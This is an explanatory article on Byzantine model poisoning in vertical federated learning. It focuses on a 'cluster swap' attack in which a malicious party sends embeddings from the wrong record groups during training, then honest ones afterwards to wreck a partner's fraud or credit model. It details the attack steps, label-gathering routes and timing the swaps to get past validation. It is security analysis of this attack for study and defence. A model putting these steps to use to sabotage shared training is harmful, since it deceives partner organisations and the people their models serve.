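# Byzantine model poisoning in vertical federated learning: attacks that break the links between parties' features

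## What is vertical federated learning, and what links the parties' data?

In vertical federated learning (VFL), organisations that hold different information about the same people or objects train one machine-learning model together without sharing their raw data. A bank and a telecoms company with customers in common could use it to detect fraud. The bank knows its customers' balances and payments, and which past transfers were fraudulent. The telecoms company knows when a customer changed handsets or SIM cards. Each company converts what it knows about a customer into a list of numbers, and a model learns from each customer's two lists together.

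In Byzantine model poisoning, one of the participants sabotages this training. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes a form of it in which the saboteur sends numbers that look normal but belong to the wrong customers. The model then learns false connections between the companies' data and predicts badly once it is in use. The three-page paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, and is the only source for this exact form of the attack.

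Google proposed federated learning in 2016 as a way to train models across millions of phones without the data leaving the device (Liu, Kang and colleagues, *Vertical Federated Learning*, 2022). The idea soon spread to companies. In *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), Yang and colleagues separated the vertical case from the older horizontal one, using the example of a bank and an online retailer in the same city, which share many customers but hold very different records about them. Liu and colleagues report that the Chinese bank WeBank has used vertical federated learning with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for its business customers. They also note that partners in such projects usually come from different industries and so are inclined to cooperate rather than compete. That may partly explain why so much design work went into keeping data private and rather little into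 catching a partner who cheats.

A record is all the data the parties jointly hold about one customer, and a view is the part of it that one party holds. The active party, here the bank, holds the labels, which are the correct answers the model should learn to predict (fraud or no fraud), and usually runs the server. A passive party, here the telecoms company, contributes features but holds no labels. There can be several passive parties, and in some set-ups the active party has no features of its own.

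### One round of training

To start training, the two companies have to find out which customers they share, preferably without revealing the rest of their customer lists. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that produces a list of the identifiers both companies hold. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) explains that this procedure can keep all other identifiers hidden. It confirms that both companies have a customer 20718, for example, but doesn't check the data that either has filed under that number.

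Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, set out what happens next. The active party picks a small batch of identifiers and sends them to the passive parties. Each party looks up its own features for those customers and feeds them into its bottom model, a neural network that it keeps to itself. Out comes an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises the party's view of one record. (Some papers, Tasneem's included, write of "smashed" features or embeddings.) For party k, with features x_k and bottom model f_k:

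h_k = f_k(x_k)

The passive parties send their embeddings to the server. The server places all the embeddings for one customer end to end, so that two vectors of 32 numbers become one of 64, and passes the result to the top model g, its own network. The top model returns a prediction:

ŷ = g(h_1, ..., h_M)

where M is the number of parties that supply features. The server now compares the prediction with the label and calculates the loss, a single number that grows with the error. With cross-entropy, a common choice for classification, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If customer 20718 was in fact a victim of fraud and the model put the chance of fraud at 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Had the model put it at 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.

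Then the correction travels backwards. The server adjusts the top model to reduce the loss. It also calculates, for each party, the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's embedding: one number per coordinate, showing how the loss would change if that coordinate moved a little. It returns these gradients, and each party uses the chain rule to work out how to change its own parameters θ_k:

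∂L/∂θ_k = (∂L/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂θ_k)

The server supplies the first factor, and the party calculates the second locally. Their product, summed over the batch, is the update to the bottom model. The parties repeat the round with new batches until the loss stops falling or they reach a number of passes agreed in advance.

The bank knows the task and the labels but never sees the telecoms company's data. The telecoms company sees neither the labels nor the bank's embeddings, and it need not know what the model is for. Zhao and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the defining feature of VFL. It makes the collaboration acceptable to both companies, but it also means that the server cannot directly confirm that h_k came from the right customer's features, or from f_k at all.

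Encryption does not close that gap. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the protocol in which the parties encrypt both embeddings and gradients, often with a third party managing the encryption and decryption. This stops outsiders and partners from reading the values, but a party can still send incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues distinguish VFL systems with a trainable top model on the server from those in which the server only applies a fixed function, such as a sigmoid, to the parties' outputs. Other versions of VFL use decision trees. Tasneem's attack targets systems with a trainable top model, because that model is trained on what the parties send.

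### Prediction still needs every party

After training, no party has the complete model. The bank has the top model and its own bottom model, the telecoms company has the other bottom model, and the top model needs an embedding from each bottom model. When a customer orders a transfer, the bank sends the customer's identifier to the telecoms company, receives an embedding, and joins it to its own to obtain a prediction. In some designs a neutral coordinator combines the parties' outputs, but every party still has to take part. In *PRIVEE* (2025), for instance, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues assume a trusted coordinator that adds up class scores from all the parties.

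A bank that comes to distrust its partner cannot simply cut it off, because the top model would lose part of its input. According to Zhao and colleagues, excluding a suspect typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch. Because parties stay involved after training, a dishonest one can also attack at either stage or both. For example, it can send false embeddings during training and honest ones afterwards.

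### What joins one party's data to another's

Suppose that customer 20718 sends a large sum to an unfamiliar account on a Tuesday night. The bank sees a slightly unusual payment, which could be for a car. The telecoms company sees that someone moved the customer's phone number to a new SIM card that morning, as happens when people lose their phones. Together, these facts suggest that a thief has taken over the number to intercept the bank's security codes, a conclusion that neither company could have drawn from its own data.

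A cross-view association is a statistical link between the features that different parties hold for the same record. Tasneem uses the term without defining it formally, but an invented example illustrates it. Suppose that among 1,000 customers, 50 make an unusual transfer and 50 get a new SIM card. Ten customers do both, and 9 of them are fraud victims. There is one more victim among the 40 who only made a transfer, and one more among the 40 who only got a new SIM card.

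Of the 50 records with an unusual transfer, 10 are then fraud cases, or 20%, and the same is true of the 50 with a new SIM card. Among records with both signs, the fraud rate is 90%. If each bank record were instead paired with the telecoms data of a randomly chosen customer, there would still be 50 unusual transfers and 50 new cards, and each company's own statistics would be unchanged. But only 2 or 3 records would show both signs, by chance, and the expected fraud rate among them would be 20%, the same as for either sign alone, so the collaboration would no longer be worthwhile.

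The top model has to learn such links from embeddings alone. In effect, it learns that a certain region of the bank's vectors indicates fraud when paired with a certain region of the telecoms company's vectors. The coordinates have no agreed meaning that the bank could look up. The same customer's embedding also differs from one round to the next, because the bottom models keep changing during training. The label is the only outside evidence the server has. If the telecoms company consistently attached the wrong vectors to a group of customers, training would fit the top model to the wrong combination.

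Descriptions differ on how much the server can see. Tasneem writes that VFL servers observe only fused embeddings, that is, the joined vector. In the protocol that Zhao and colleagues describe, the server receives each party's embedding separately and joins them itself, which would at least let it check one party's contributions against another's. Their protocol is the standard one, so a server would normally have the separate vectors unless encryption hides them.

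Mutual information measures the strength of such links as the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that customers fall into two equally large classes, A and B, and that each company's embedding points clearly to one class or the other. Without other information, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the bank's class. If the telecoms embedding always points to the same class as the bank's, it removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they agree in 90% of records, split evenly between the classes, it falls to about 0.53 bits. If they agree in 50%, as they would by chance, it is zero. But if they *always disagree*, it is 1 bit again, because the telecoms embedding still determines the bank's class. Mutual information therefore measures how strong a link is, but not whether it is the true one.

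### How the horizontal case differs

Most research on sabotage in federated learning concerns horizontal federated learning (HFL), where the parties hold the same features for different records. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) gives the example of regional branches of one bank that train a loan model together. The branches record the same information about different customers. The table is based on the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

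| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' data differ in | records | features |
| Example | branches of one bank | a bank and a telecoms company |
| Parties exchange | model parameters or their gradients | embeddings and the gradients for them |
| After training, each party has | the shared global model | its own local model |
| Prediction requires | one party | all parties |

The row on what the parties exchange matters most for security. In HFL, every participant proposes changes to the same model, so the third number in one branch's update refers to the same parameter as the third number in another's. The server can therefore average the updates and detect one that points in an unusual direction. In VFL, the third coordinate of the bank's embedding is unrelated to the third coordinate of the telecoms embedding. Tasneem argues that defences from HFL are unreliable in this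 setting because they rely on shared features and on similarity between updates.

### Byzantine parties and kinds of poisoning

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that represents computers as the generals of an army camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger and have to agree on a plan, but some are traitors who "may do anything they wish", including telling different generals different things. With unsigned messages, the problem has a solution only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Lamport later explained that he first made the generals Albanian because Albania was then a closed country and he wanted a nationality that would offend no reader. They became Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians also live elsewhere.

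In machine learning, "Byzantine" refers to participants that behave arbitrarily, as the traitors do, rather than to the problem of reaching agreement. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studied training in which many computers each propose an update to one model and some of them fail in arbitrary ways. It showed that no rule that forms a linear combination of the proposals, such as plain averaging, can tolerate even one such failure. Research on robust aggregation addresses this problem by looking for ways to combine updates so that a minority of bad ones has little effect.

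A Byzantine party in VFL is a participant that may send anything instead of following the protocol, whether by accident or on purpose. For example, if an engineer at the telecoms company sorted one column of a table but not the others, the company would send real customers' data under other customers' numbers, and the server could not easily tell this from sabotage. An attacker, however, can choose the errors that do the most harm.

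Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training. Writers usually distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training examples and then follows the protocol, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with what it sends during training. The distinction is less clear in VFL. When the server asks for customer A, a telecoms company could give its bottom model customer B's features, or it could calculate both embeddings correctly and send B's instead of A's. If the bottom model is the same, the server receives the same vector either way. Tasneem calls the attack model poisoning, which fits because the attacker swaps the embeddings before sending them.

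Attacks also differ in purpose. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers intact. The attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a pattern in the embedding, and adds the trigger later whenever it wants that answer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a maker of wearable devices that supplies data to an insurer and uses a trigger to get an ineligible applicant approved. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower accuracy overall. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction among destructive attacks. In the fraud example, a backdoor would let a few selected transfers through, while untargeted poisoning would make the bank's fraud detector less accurate for customers in general.

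Tasneem observes that most work on poisoning in VFL has dealt with backdoors. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* describes an untargeted attack that uses a cluster swap, in which the malicious party sends embeddings from one group of records for the records of another group.

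## What can the malicious party see and do, and what does it want?

The attacker in a cluster swap is an ordinary participant in the training. Tasneem assumes it has no access to the other party's data, the server or the top model. It has what the telecoms company in the bank's project would have, plus the correct labels for a small share of the records. The table sets out this threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker can do, see and know). Inference here means prediction with the finished model.

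| | In Tasneem's attack |
|---|---|
| Malicious parties | one, in a two-party system |
| Controls | its own features, bottom model and embeddings |
| Receives | gradients for its embeddings, as any party does |
| Knows about the labels | the correct ones for 0.5% to 10% of records in the tests |
| During training | sends embeddings from the wrong group of records |
| At inference | sends the correct embeddings |
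| Aim | lower accuracy overall |

Tasneem refers only to a malicious client, but the role fits a passive party. The bank owns the labels and would suffer from a bad model, so it has no reason to sabotage it. Liu and colleagues also treat passive parties as the typical attackers and the active party as the victim.

Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that real deployments most commonly have two parties. Having only two parties also favours the attacker, who then supplies half of the top model's input if all embeddings have the same length. With sixteen parties, the attacker would supply 6.25%. Tasneem leaves tests with 4, 8 and 16 parties to future work.

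With only two parties, there is also no third party to check them against. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* that if one of two parties is malicious, nobody can determine whose features give the correct answer. They assume a neutral server. A bank that runs the server instead knows that it isn't the malicious party, but it still can't easily tell a dishonest partner from one with poor data.

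### What the party controls and when it acts

A malicious party breaks the protocol, whereas an honest-but-curious party follows it but tries to learn its partners' secrets from what it receives. Much of the security research on VFL assumes that parties are honest-but-curious. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), for instance, explicitly rules out a party that sends incorrect embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of cryptographic defences, 21 of the 22 entries assume honest-but-curious parties. Wu and colleagues list 23 representative VFL algorithms. All of them address data privacy, but only six address the security of the model.

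Tasneem's safest assumption is nevertheless that the telecoms company controls its embeddings, because the bottom model runs on its own machines. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker that can send any embedding and can alter the gradients it receives before using them to update its bottom model. It cannot choose which records to train on, because the active party picks the batches.

It is less clear whether the malicious party sees the predictions. Qiu and colleagues think it might, because the partners may use the predicted probabilities in their own decisions or need them to calculate each party's share of the profit. Zhao and colleagues reply that passive parties in VFL have no access to the top model's output. In practice, the contract could grant or deny that access. The cluster swap works without predictions, but a saboteur who never saw any would have trouble telling whether the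 attack had succeeded.

The timing of the swaps matters more, because the damage comes from the change to correct embeddings after training. If the telecoms company kept swapping, the top model would receive the combinations it had learned and would work more or less normally. But a bank would usually test the model before using it, on records kept out of training. If the telecoms company sent correct embeddings during this test, the bank would see the poor accuracy and could decide not to use the model. To get past the test, the telecoms company would have to keep swapping until the test ended, so it would need to know or guess when that would happen. Tasneem specifies what the party sends in training and at inference, but not in between.

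### Where would the labels come from?

The weakest assumption in the threat model is that the malicious party has labelled records. These help it sort its own records into groups that match the classes, so that it can choose which groups to swap. But the labels belong to the bank, which may have chosen VFL partly to keep them private.

A malicious party could get some labels by asking customers. Qiu and colleagues note that a party knows which customers are in the training set. A financial firm could approach a few of them as an adviser, ask how much they have borrowed from the target bank, and infer their credit ratings. The paper considers an attacker with about 1% of the labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) suggests that an attacker could buy labelled data or negotiate for it.

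Another way is to work the labels out from the gradients that the server returns. This is easiest when the server has no trainable top model and simply adds up the parties' scores for each class, then turns the totals into probabilities with a fixed function called softmax. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of class c is

∂L/∂s_c = p_c − y_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the party receives −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The negative number gives the label away. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of up to 100% for this method.

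A trainable top model, which Tasneem's attack requires, hides that simple pattern. Liu and colleagues explain that with only two classes, attackers can still separate the records by the length or direction of their gradients. Encrypting the gradients for single records makes this harder. But a party may still see its bottom model's gradients averaged over a batch, and researchers have recovered labels from those too. *LEA* (2026) describes a label inference attack that needs no labelled examples. In principle, false embeddings wouldn't stop these methods from working, because the server calculates each gradient from the record's true label. Tasneem mentions that gradients may leak information, but the attacker in Tasneem's attack doesn't use them.

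Others doubt that attackers could get the labels they need. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) warns that balanced labelled samples can be "difficult or impossible to obtain" in real applications. Zhao and colleagues argue that a passive party would not even know the task, what the classes mean or how many there are. They find that none of the existing backdoor attacks on VFL is feasible under that assumption.

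This objection applies more strongly to backdoors than to the cluster swap, because an attacker who wants a particular loan approved has to know which class means "approve", while one who only wants the model to make mistakes only needs to know which records belong together. Zhao and colleagues propose grouping records of the same class, without knowledge of the task, as the first step of a realistic backdoor. Their tests suggest that this is far from reliable, since the label inference in one attack worked well on a dataset of vehicle signals but failed on satellite images. However, the task may be hard to keep secret. If a bank asks a telecoms company for records of SIM changes, the company can probably guess that the subject is fraud.

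A percentage of labels that gives a balanced sample of Tasneem's test data could be useless for fraud. In MNIST, one of the test datasets and a standard collection of handwritten digits, a random 1% of the 60,000 training images would be 600 images, or about 60 of each digit. In the invented fraud example, 11 of 1,000 customers were victims. A random 1% is 10 customers, and the chance that at least one of them is a victim is only about one in ten. The telecoms company might do better than chance, because people who lose their number to a thief are likely to complain to it.

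### Why sabotage a model you help to build?

Tasneem says an attack could cause widespread misclassification in a joint credit-scoring model, but gives the attacker no particular motive. In Qiu and colleagues' paper, the attacker makes money by changing the outcome of people's loan applications, which requires control over individual decisions. A general loss of accuracy would not guarantee a paying client a particular decision, so this motive explains a backdoor much better than a cluster swap.

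Competition is a possible motive but not an obvious one, since VFL partners usually work in different industries. However, a telecoms company with its own payment service might gain if the bank's fraud losses rose. It would be taking a considerable risk, because the bank knows who its partners are and, in a two-party project, has only one to suspect.

An intruder has less to lose. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classes model poisoning as an attack by insiders, but a criminal who had broken into the telecoms company's systems would be in the same position as an insider. A fraud gang would benefit from a worse detector even if it couldn't choose which transfers got through. It would also already know some of the labels, because it knows whom it has robbed and nearly everyone else belongs to the other class. The telecoms company might not know that any of this was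 happening. This scenario is conjecture, but the gang's motive fits an untargeted attack better than the other possible motives do.

Wu and colleagues describe free-riders, which send random or inferred data to obtain a model without contributing anything useful. Free-riding is a poor explanation for a cluster swap because the attacker has to collect labels, train an extra model and sort its records into groups, which is more work than taking part honestly. A free-rider also wants the joint model to succeed.

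Wu and colleagues also describe contribution fraud, in which a party inflates its measured contribution to earn a larger reward. Liu and colleagues mention methods that value a party's data by mutual information, which measures how strong a link is but not whether it is the true one. Under these methods, a saboteur that swapped its groups consistently could at least keep a good score and keep being paid throughout training.

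### What the server can see

Tasneem writes that servers see only fused embeddings, but what that hides depends on how the server fuses them.

If the two parties' numbers are placed end to end, the bank can see all of the telecoms company's numbers. With 32 numbers from each party, the telecoms company's are numbers 33 to 64, and the bank can store them and compare them with earlier ones.

Some privacy-preserving designs do hide the individual embeddings. In *EASTER* (2023), each passive party k adds a random vector r_k to its embedding E_k before sending it. The random vectors sum to zero, so they cancel out when the active party takes the average:

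E = (1/C) · (E_a + Σ_k (E_k + r_k)) = (1/C) · (E_a + Σ_k E_k)

Here E_a is the active party's own embedding and C is the number of parties. *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023) proposes a system in which the parties also mask their embeddings with noise, which the server removes only from the combined embedding. A server that sees only a combined embedding cannot inspect any single party's contribution.

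This protection needs a crowd, though. With a single passive party, the one random vector has to be zero for the sum to be zero. And whatever the masking, an active party that knows the average and its own embedding can calculate its only partner's:

E_1 = 2E − E_a

So in a two-party project where the bank contributes features and runs the server, even an averaged embedding reveals what the telecoms company sent. Tasneem's statement about fused embeddings would hold for two parties if a separate server received only the sum, or if encryption hid the values. Tasneem doesn't specify whether the server is one of the two parties. One of the defences tested in the paper monitors smashed features, so the server in those tests must see either one party's embedding or the combination, but the paper doesn't specify which.

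The available defences depend on whether the server can see each party's embedding separately. If so, it can compare one party's embedding with another's. Hiding the individual embeddings for privacy also hides evidence of sabotage, because the server can then monitor only their combination, the loss and the predictions. If it notices a problem and there are several partners, it won't know which one is responsible.

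### Model poisoning without sending a model

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the term "model update poisoning", which suits the horizontal case. A party in VFL sends no model updates, but its embeddings enter directly into the server's changes to the top model. Suppose that the first layer of the top model calculates z = Wh + b, where h is the joined embedding, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is

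∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) · hᵀ

So each weight's correction is an error signal multiplied by one coordinate of h. The telecoms company supplies half of those coordinates, so if it sends the wrong customer's vector, the server calculates the wrong correction and applies it to its own model.

Terminology varies. Ye and colleagues call it a data-level attack when some parties' record identifiers are out of order, although the server would again receive real embeddings for the wrong records.

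The attack is more limited than the term "Byzantine" suggests. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats Byzantine attacks as the worst case, whereas Tasneem's saboteur sends only plausible vectors and becomes honest after training. A defence that stopped this saboteur might still fail against a party that sent implausible vectors and stayed malicious after training.

### Real deployments and incidents

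There may be few systems to attack yet. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at WeBank, write that very few VFL systems are in real use and conclude that the algorithms are not ready for widespread deployment. In 2022, Liu and colleagues, who also include WeBank researchers, wrote that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly. Both claims could be true if there were very few projects to begin with.

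Wu and colleagues also measured how often records in separate databases could be matched. They sampled 1,000 databases at a time from WikiDBs, a public collection of 100,000 drawn from Wikidata, and examined the pairs with related contents. Only 0.2% of these potential VFL pairs matched fully. Another 70.9% had features in common but no exact matches. Companies choose partners with whom they share customers, so the share of full matches is probably much higher in commercial projects. Still, most VFL research makes the convenient assumption that records match exactly. Where parties can match records only approximately, such as houses by their coordinates, honest mismatches would be common, and a saboteur's would be harder to distinguish from them.

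Organisational problems, rather than sabotage, may be holding these projects back. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) compares 200 highly cited papers on federated learning between organisations, vertical or not, with 21 interviews with people involved in it. The papers concentrate on technical problems, such as communication and differences between the parties' data. The interviewees emphasised organisational ones, such as a lack of awareness and the need for suitable platforms.

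Tasneem, Wu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues report no real case in which a party sabotaged a VFL model. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies have little reason to publicise such a failure, and the victim of a successful cluster swap might conclude only that its partner's data wasn't very useful.

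## How does swapping groups of embeddings break the links between the parties' data?

Tasneem's attack has two stages: the malicious party first sorts its records into groups, then swaps the groups' embeddings during training.

### Sorting the records into groups

To find the groups, the party uses only its own features to train an encoder, a neural network that turns each record into a vector. Tasneem uses SimCLR, a method from 2020 for learning from images without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give these copies similar vectors and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones. The vectors of images that look alike tend to end up close together, so sevens gather in one region and zeros in another.

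A Gaussian mixture model then divides the vectors into K clusters. It fits K bell-shaped distributions to the vectors, estimating the centre and spread of each, and assigns every record to the distribution most likely to have produced its vector.

Tasneem calls the encoder semi-supervised, meaning it learns from a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones, but doesn't explain how the attack uses the labels. They could help train the encoder or show which clusters belong to the same class. Tasneem does report that more labels produce cleaner clusters. It is also unclear how the attacker would apply SimCLR to the tabular dataset in the tests, since cropping a row of a table has no obvious meaning.

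Sorting is harder in VFL because each party holds only part of each record. A party that held only the right half of each handwritten digit would have trouble telling a 3 from an 8. If it put both digits in one cluster, it would swap them as one group.

The last step is to decide which clusters to exchange. The party measures the distance between the centres of every pair of clusters and picks, for cluster i, the cluster furthest away:

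j(i) = the j that maximises ‖c_i − c_j‖

where c_i is the centre of cluster i. Tasneem's reasoning is that the most distant cluster will cause the greatest mismatch at the server.

### Sending the wrong group's embeddings

When the server asks for a record in cluster i, the malicious party picks a record from cluster j(i) and sends that record's embedding instead. Tasneem says the party makes the substitution in its own feature space before sending anything, but doesn't specify whether the vectors come from the SimCLR encoder or the bottom model. The bottom model seems the more natural choice. It changes from round to round, so the party could run the substitute record's features through it each time and send the output.

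The server then returns gradients it calculated using the label of the record it requested. If the party uses them to update its bottom model as usual, the bottom model learns to make cluster j's features useful for predicting cluster i's labels. All the networks in the system are then learning from a dataset in which one party's rows are in the wrong places.

In the invented fraud example, 50 of 1,000 customers made an unusual transfer and 50 got a new SIM card. Ten did both, and 9 of those were fraud victims. Suppose the telecoms company groups its customers by whether they have a new card and swaps the two groups' vectors. Of the 50 records with an unusual transfer, 10 now have a "no new card" vector, and 9 of those are fraud. The other 40 have a "new card" vector, and one of those is fraud. The bank's model learns that an unusual transfer is likely to be fraud when the customer has kept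 the old card, which is correct for the data it received.

Once the model is in use, the telecoms company sends the true embeddings. Among 1,000 similar customers, the model flags the 40 who made an unusual transfer and kept their card, catching 1 victim and raising 39 false alarms. It does not flag the 10 who show both signs, 9 of whom are victims. An honestly trained model that flagged customers with both signs would have caught 9 of the 11 victims with one false alarm.

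Swapping is harder in practice when the groups differ in size. In the fraud example, the company has only 50 customers' vectors to use for the other 950, so it uses each one about 19 times. This problem hardly arises with MNIST, because its digits are almost equally common.

### Why the swap has to stop

The bank's model fails only because the telecoms company stops swapping. If the company always swapped the groups' embeddings in the same way, the top model would learn from the swapped embeddings as easily as from the original ones.

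Let u be what the bank's embedding shows about a record and t the group to which the telecoms company's true embedding belongs. An honestly trained top model computes g(u, t). Now let π be a one-to-one exchange of groups, so that the company sends π(t) instead of t. The top model can do just as well as before by learning

g′(u, v) = g(u, π⁻¹(v))

where v is the group it receives and π⁻¹ reverses the exchange. As long as v = π(t), the two exchanges cancel and g′ gives the same answers as g. When the company starts sending v = t, the model still reverses an exchange that is no longer taking place, and computes g(u, π⁻¹(t)).

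Tasneem makes the same argument in words, but the argument is exact only for group membership. Because the party sends some other record from the distant cluster, the swap loses details that distinguish members of the same group. A barely legible 4 might arrive as a clear 9, leaving the top model with no sign that the malicious party's view of the record is doubtful. Accuracy during training could therefore fall a little even under a consistent swap.

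### A worked example with four classes

The harm from the change depends on how much the model relies on the malicious party. Suppose there are four equally common classes. The bank's view of a record points to the right class 70% of the time and to each wrong class 10% of the time. The telecoms company's view points to the right class 90% of the time and to each wrong class one time in 30. Within a class, the two views err independently.

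If the views disagree, the top model has to compare two explanations. The chance that the company is right and the bank has made that particular mistake is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the bank is right and the company is wrong is proportional to 0.7 × 1/30, or about 0.023. The model therefore does best by always following the company, and it scores 90%.

Now the company swaps the embeddings of classes 1 and 2, and those of classes 3 and 4, throughout training. The model learns to treat a class 2 embedding as class 1, and likewise for the other swaps, and its accuracy is still 90%. When the company then sends the true embeddings, the model misclassifies every record whose embedding indicates the correct class. It is right only when the embedding wrongly indicates the class that was swapped with the correct one. This happens in one case out of 30, so accuracy falls to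 about 3%. Random guessing would achieve 25%, and the bank could have reached 70% on its own.

The company could also swap only a random subset of the records. The table shows the results for a top model that makes the best use of what it receives in training.

| Records swapped in training | Accuracy while the swaps continue | Accuracy with true embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 76% | 83% |
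| 60% | 76% | 66% |
| all | 90% | 3% |

With 40% swapped, a class 1 vector usually means class 1 but often means class 2. The model does best by following the company unless the bank's view points to the swap partner, in which case it should follow the bank. With true embeddings, the model is then right if the company is right and the bank doesn't point to the partner class (0.9 × 0.9), or if the company mistakes the record's class for the partner class and the bank is right (1/30 × 0.7). Its accuracy is therefore 83%.

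With 60% swapped, the company's embedding is more likely to mean the partner class than the class it indicates. If the bank's view indicates either class of the pair, the model picks that class. Otherwise, it picks the partner of the class that the company indicates. When the company is right, the model is therefore right only if the bank is also right (0.9 × 0.7). When the company mistakes the record for its partner, the model is right unless the bank makes the same mistake (1/30 × 0.9). Adding the two cases gives an accuracy of 66%.

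Between these points, accuracy with true embeddings falls in steps. It stays at 90% until the company swaps about 10% of the records, at 83% until it swaps half, and at 66% until it swaps about 90%, then drops to 3%. The steps are sharp because each view in the example indicates only a class. Real embeddings also contain degrees of confidence, which would probably smooth the steps.

In the table, swapping only some of the records lowers training accuracy, which might make the bank suspicious, and does moderate harm later. Swapping every record one-to-one does the most harm and leaves training accuracy unchanged, so by this measure the attacker doesn't face the trade-off between stealth and impact that Tasneem expects.

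If the bank's view is instead right 90% of the time and the company's 70%, even the full swap is harmless. The top model learns to follow the bank whenever the views disagree, so accuracy stays at 90% when the company changes its embeddings. A real model would seldom ignore a partner so completely, but the partner with the best data, which the bank would least like to lose, can still do the most damage this way.

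A false link lowers accuracy much more than a missing one. If the company sent vectors from all four groups at random during training, they would carry no information, so the model would learn to rely on the bank's data and would still score 70% when the true embeddings arrived. Erasing the link therefore lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, while replacing it with a false one lowers it by 87.

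In the four-class example, any exchange of groups works equally well, provided that every group moves and no two end up with the same embeddings. The company could send class 2 vectors for class 1, class 3 for class 2, class 4 for class 3 and class 1 for class 4, and accuracy with true embeddings would again be about 3%. In Tasneem's tests, however, a "round-robin" swap, presumably of this kind, did much less harm than the most-distant rule. So distance must matter for a reason that the example leaves out. Perhaps neighbouring clusters overlap, so that exchanging them leaves many vectors almost where they were. Neighbouring clusters might also belong to the same class, in which case exchanging them would do hardly any harm.

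### When several groups receive the same embeddings

Picking the most distant cluster doesn't always produce a one-to-one exchange. If four cluster centres lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, the fourth is the furthest from each of the other three, and the first is the furthest from the fourth. A party that followed the rule literally would send cluster 4's embeddings in place of those from clusters 1, 2 and 3, and cluster 1's embeddings in place of those from cluster 4.

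Tasneem mentions the "most distant cluster pairs", which suggests that clusters swap embeddings in pairs, but also describes replacing each target cluster with samples from the cluster furthest from it. The paper doesn't state a rule for keeping the pairs from overlapping.

The difference matters because a many-to-one map destroys information. When the top model receives a cluster 4 embedding, it cannot determine whether the record belongs to cluster 1, 2 or 3, however long it trains. In the four-class example, if the company again has the more reliable view, training accuracy would fall from 90% to about 76%, because the model would have to rely on the bank's view to distinguish the first three classes.

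The server never receives cluster 2 and 3 embeddings during training, so the model hasn't learned what they mean, and its behaviour when they appear at inference is hard to predict. If it ignored them and relied on the bank's view, accuracy with true embeddings would be about 38%. The attack would then do less damage than a one-to-one swap, with a higher risk of discovery. Tasneem's measured accuracies on MNIST range from 31% to 78%, depending on how many labels the attacker has. These are also well above 3%, but imperfect clusters could explain that just as well.

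### What record-linkage theory proves

Mismatched records were a problem long before anyone proposed causing them deliberately. Record linkage, also called entity resolution, is the task of finding which rows in two databases describe the same person. It is easy with a shared customer number but error-prone with names and dates of birth. Requiring exact matches doesn't solve the problem. *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution* (Nock, Hardy and colleagues, 2018) cites a census operation in which this would have missed 25% of the true matches.

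In the training data, an accidental mismatch looks the same as a malicious one. In their ICML paper *The Impact of Record Linkage on Learning from Feature Partitioned Data*, Nock, Hardy and colleagues (2021) worked out how such errors affect what a model learns. They claim to be the first to do so formally for supervised learning.

Their theory covers two parties, two classes and a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. One party holds the labels, coded as y = +1 or −1, and its rows stay in place. Linkage errors rearrange the other party's rows. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of T swaps of two rows each, and ρ is the share of swaps between rows of different classes.

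The proof depends on a quantity called the mean operator, which adds up all the records' feature vectors x, each multiplied by its label:

μ = Σ_i y_i x_i

Exchanging the second party's rows for records u and v changes its part of μ by

(y_u − y_v) · (x_v − x_u)

If the two records are in the same class, the first bracket is zero and μ stays the same. If they are in different classes, μ shifts by twice the difference between the rows. For the family of losses the proof uses, the best linear classifier is a matrix multiplied by μ, so only mismatches between classes affect the classifier through μ.

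Mismatches within a class aren't entirely harmless, because the matrix depends on how the two parties' features vary together, which any mismatch can disturb. Nock and colleagues prove a limit that includes both effects:

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ (ξ/m) · T² · (‖θ_0‖ + ρ·C)

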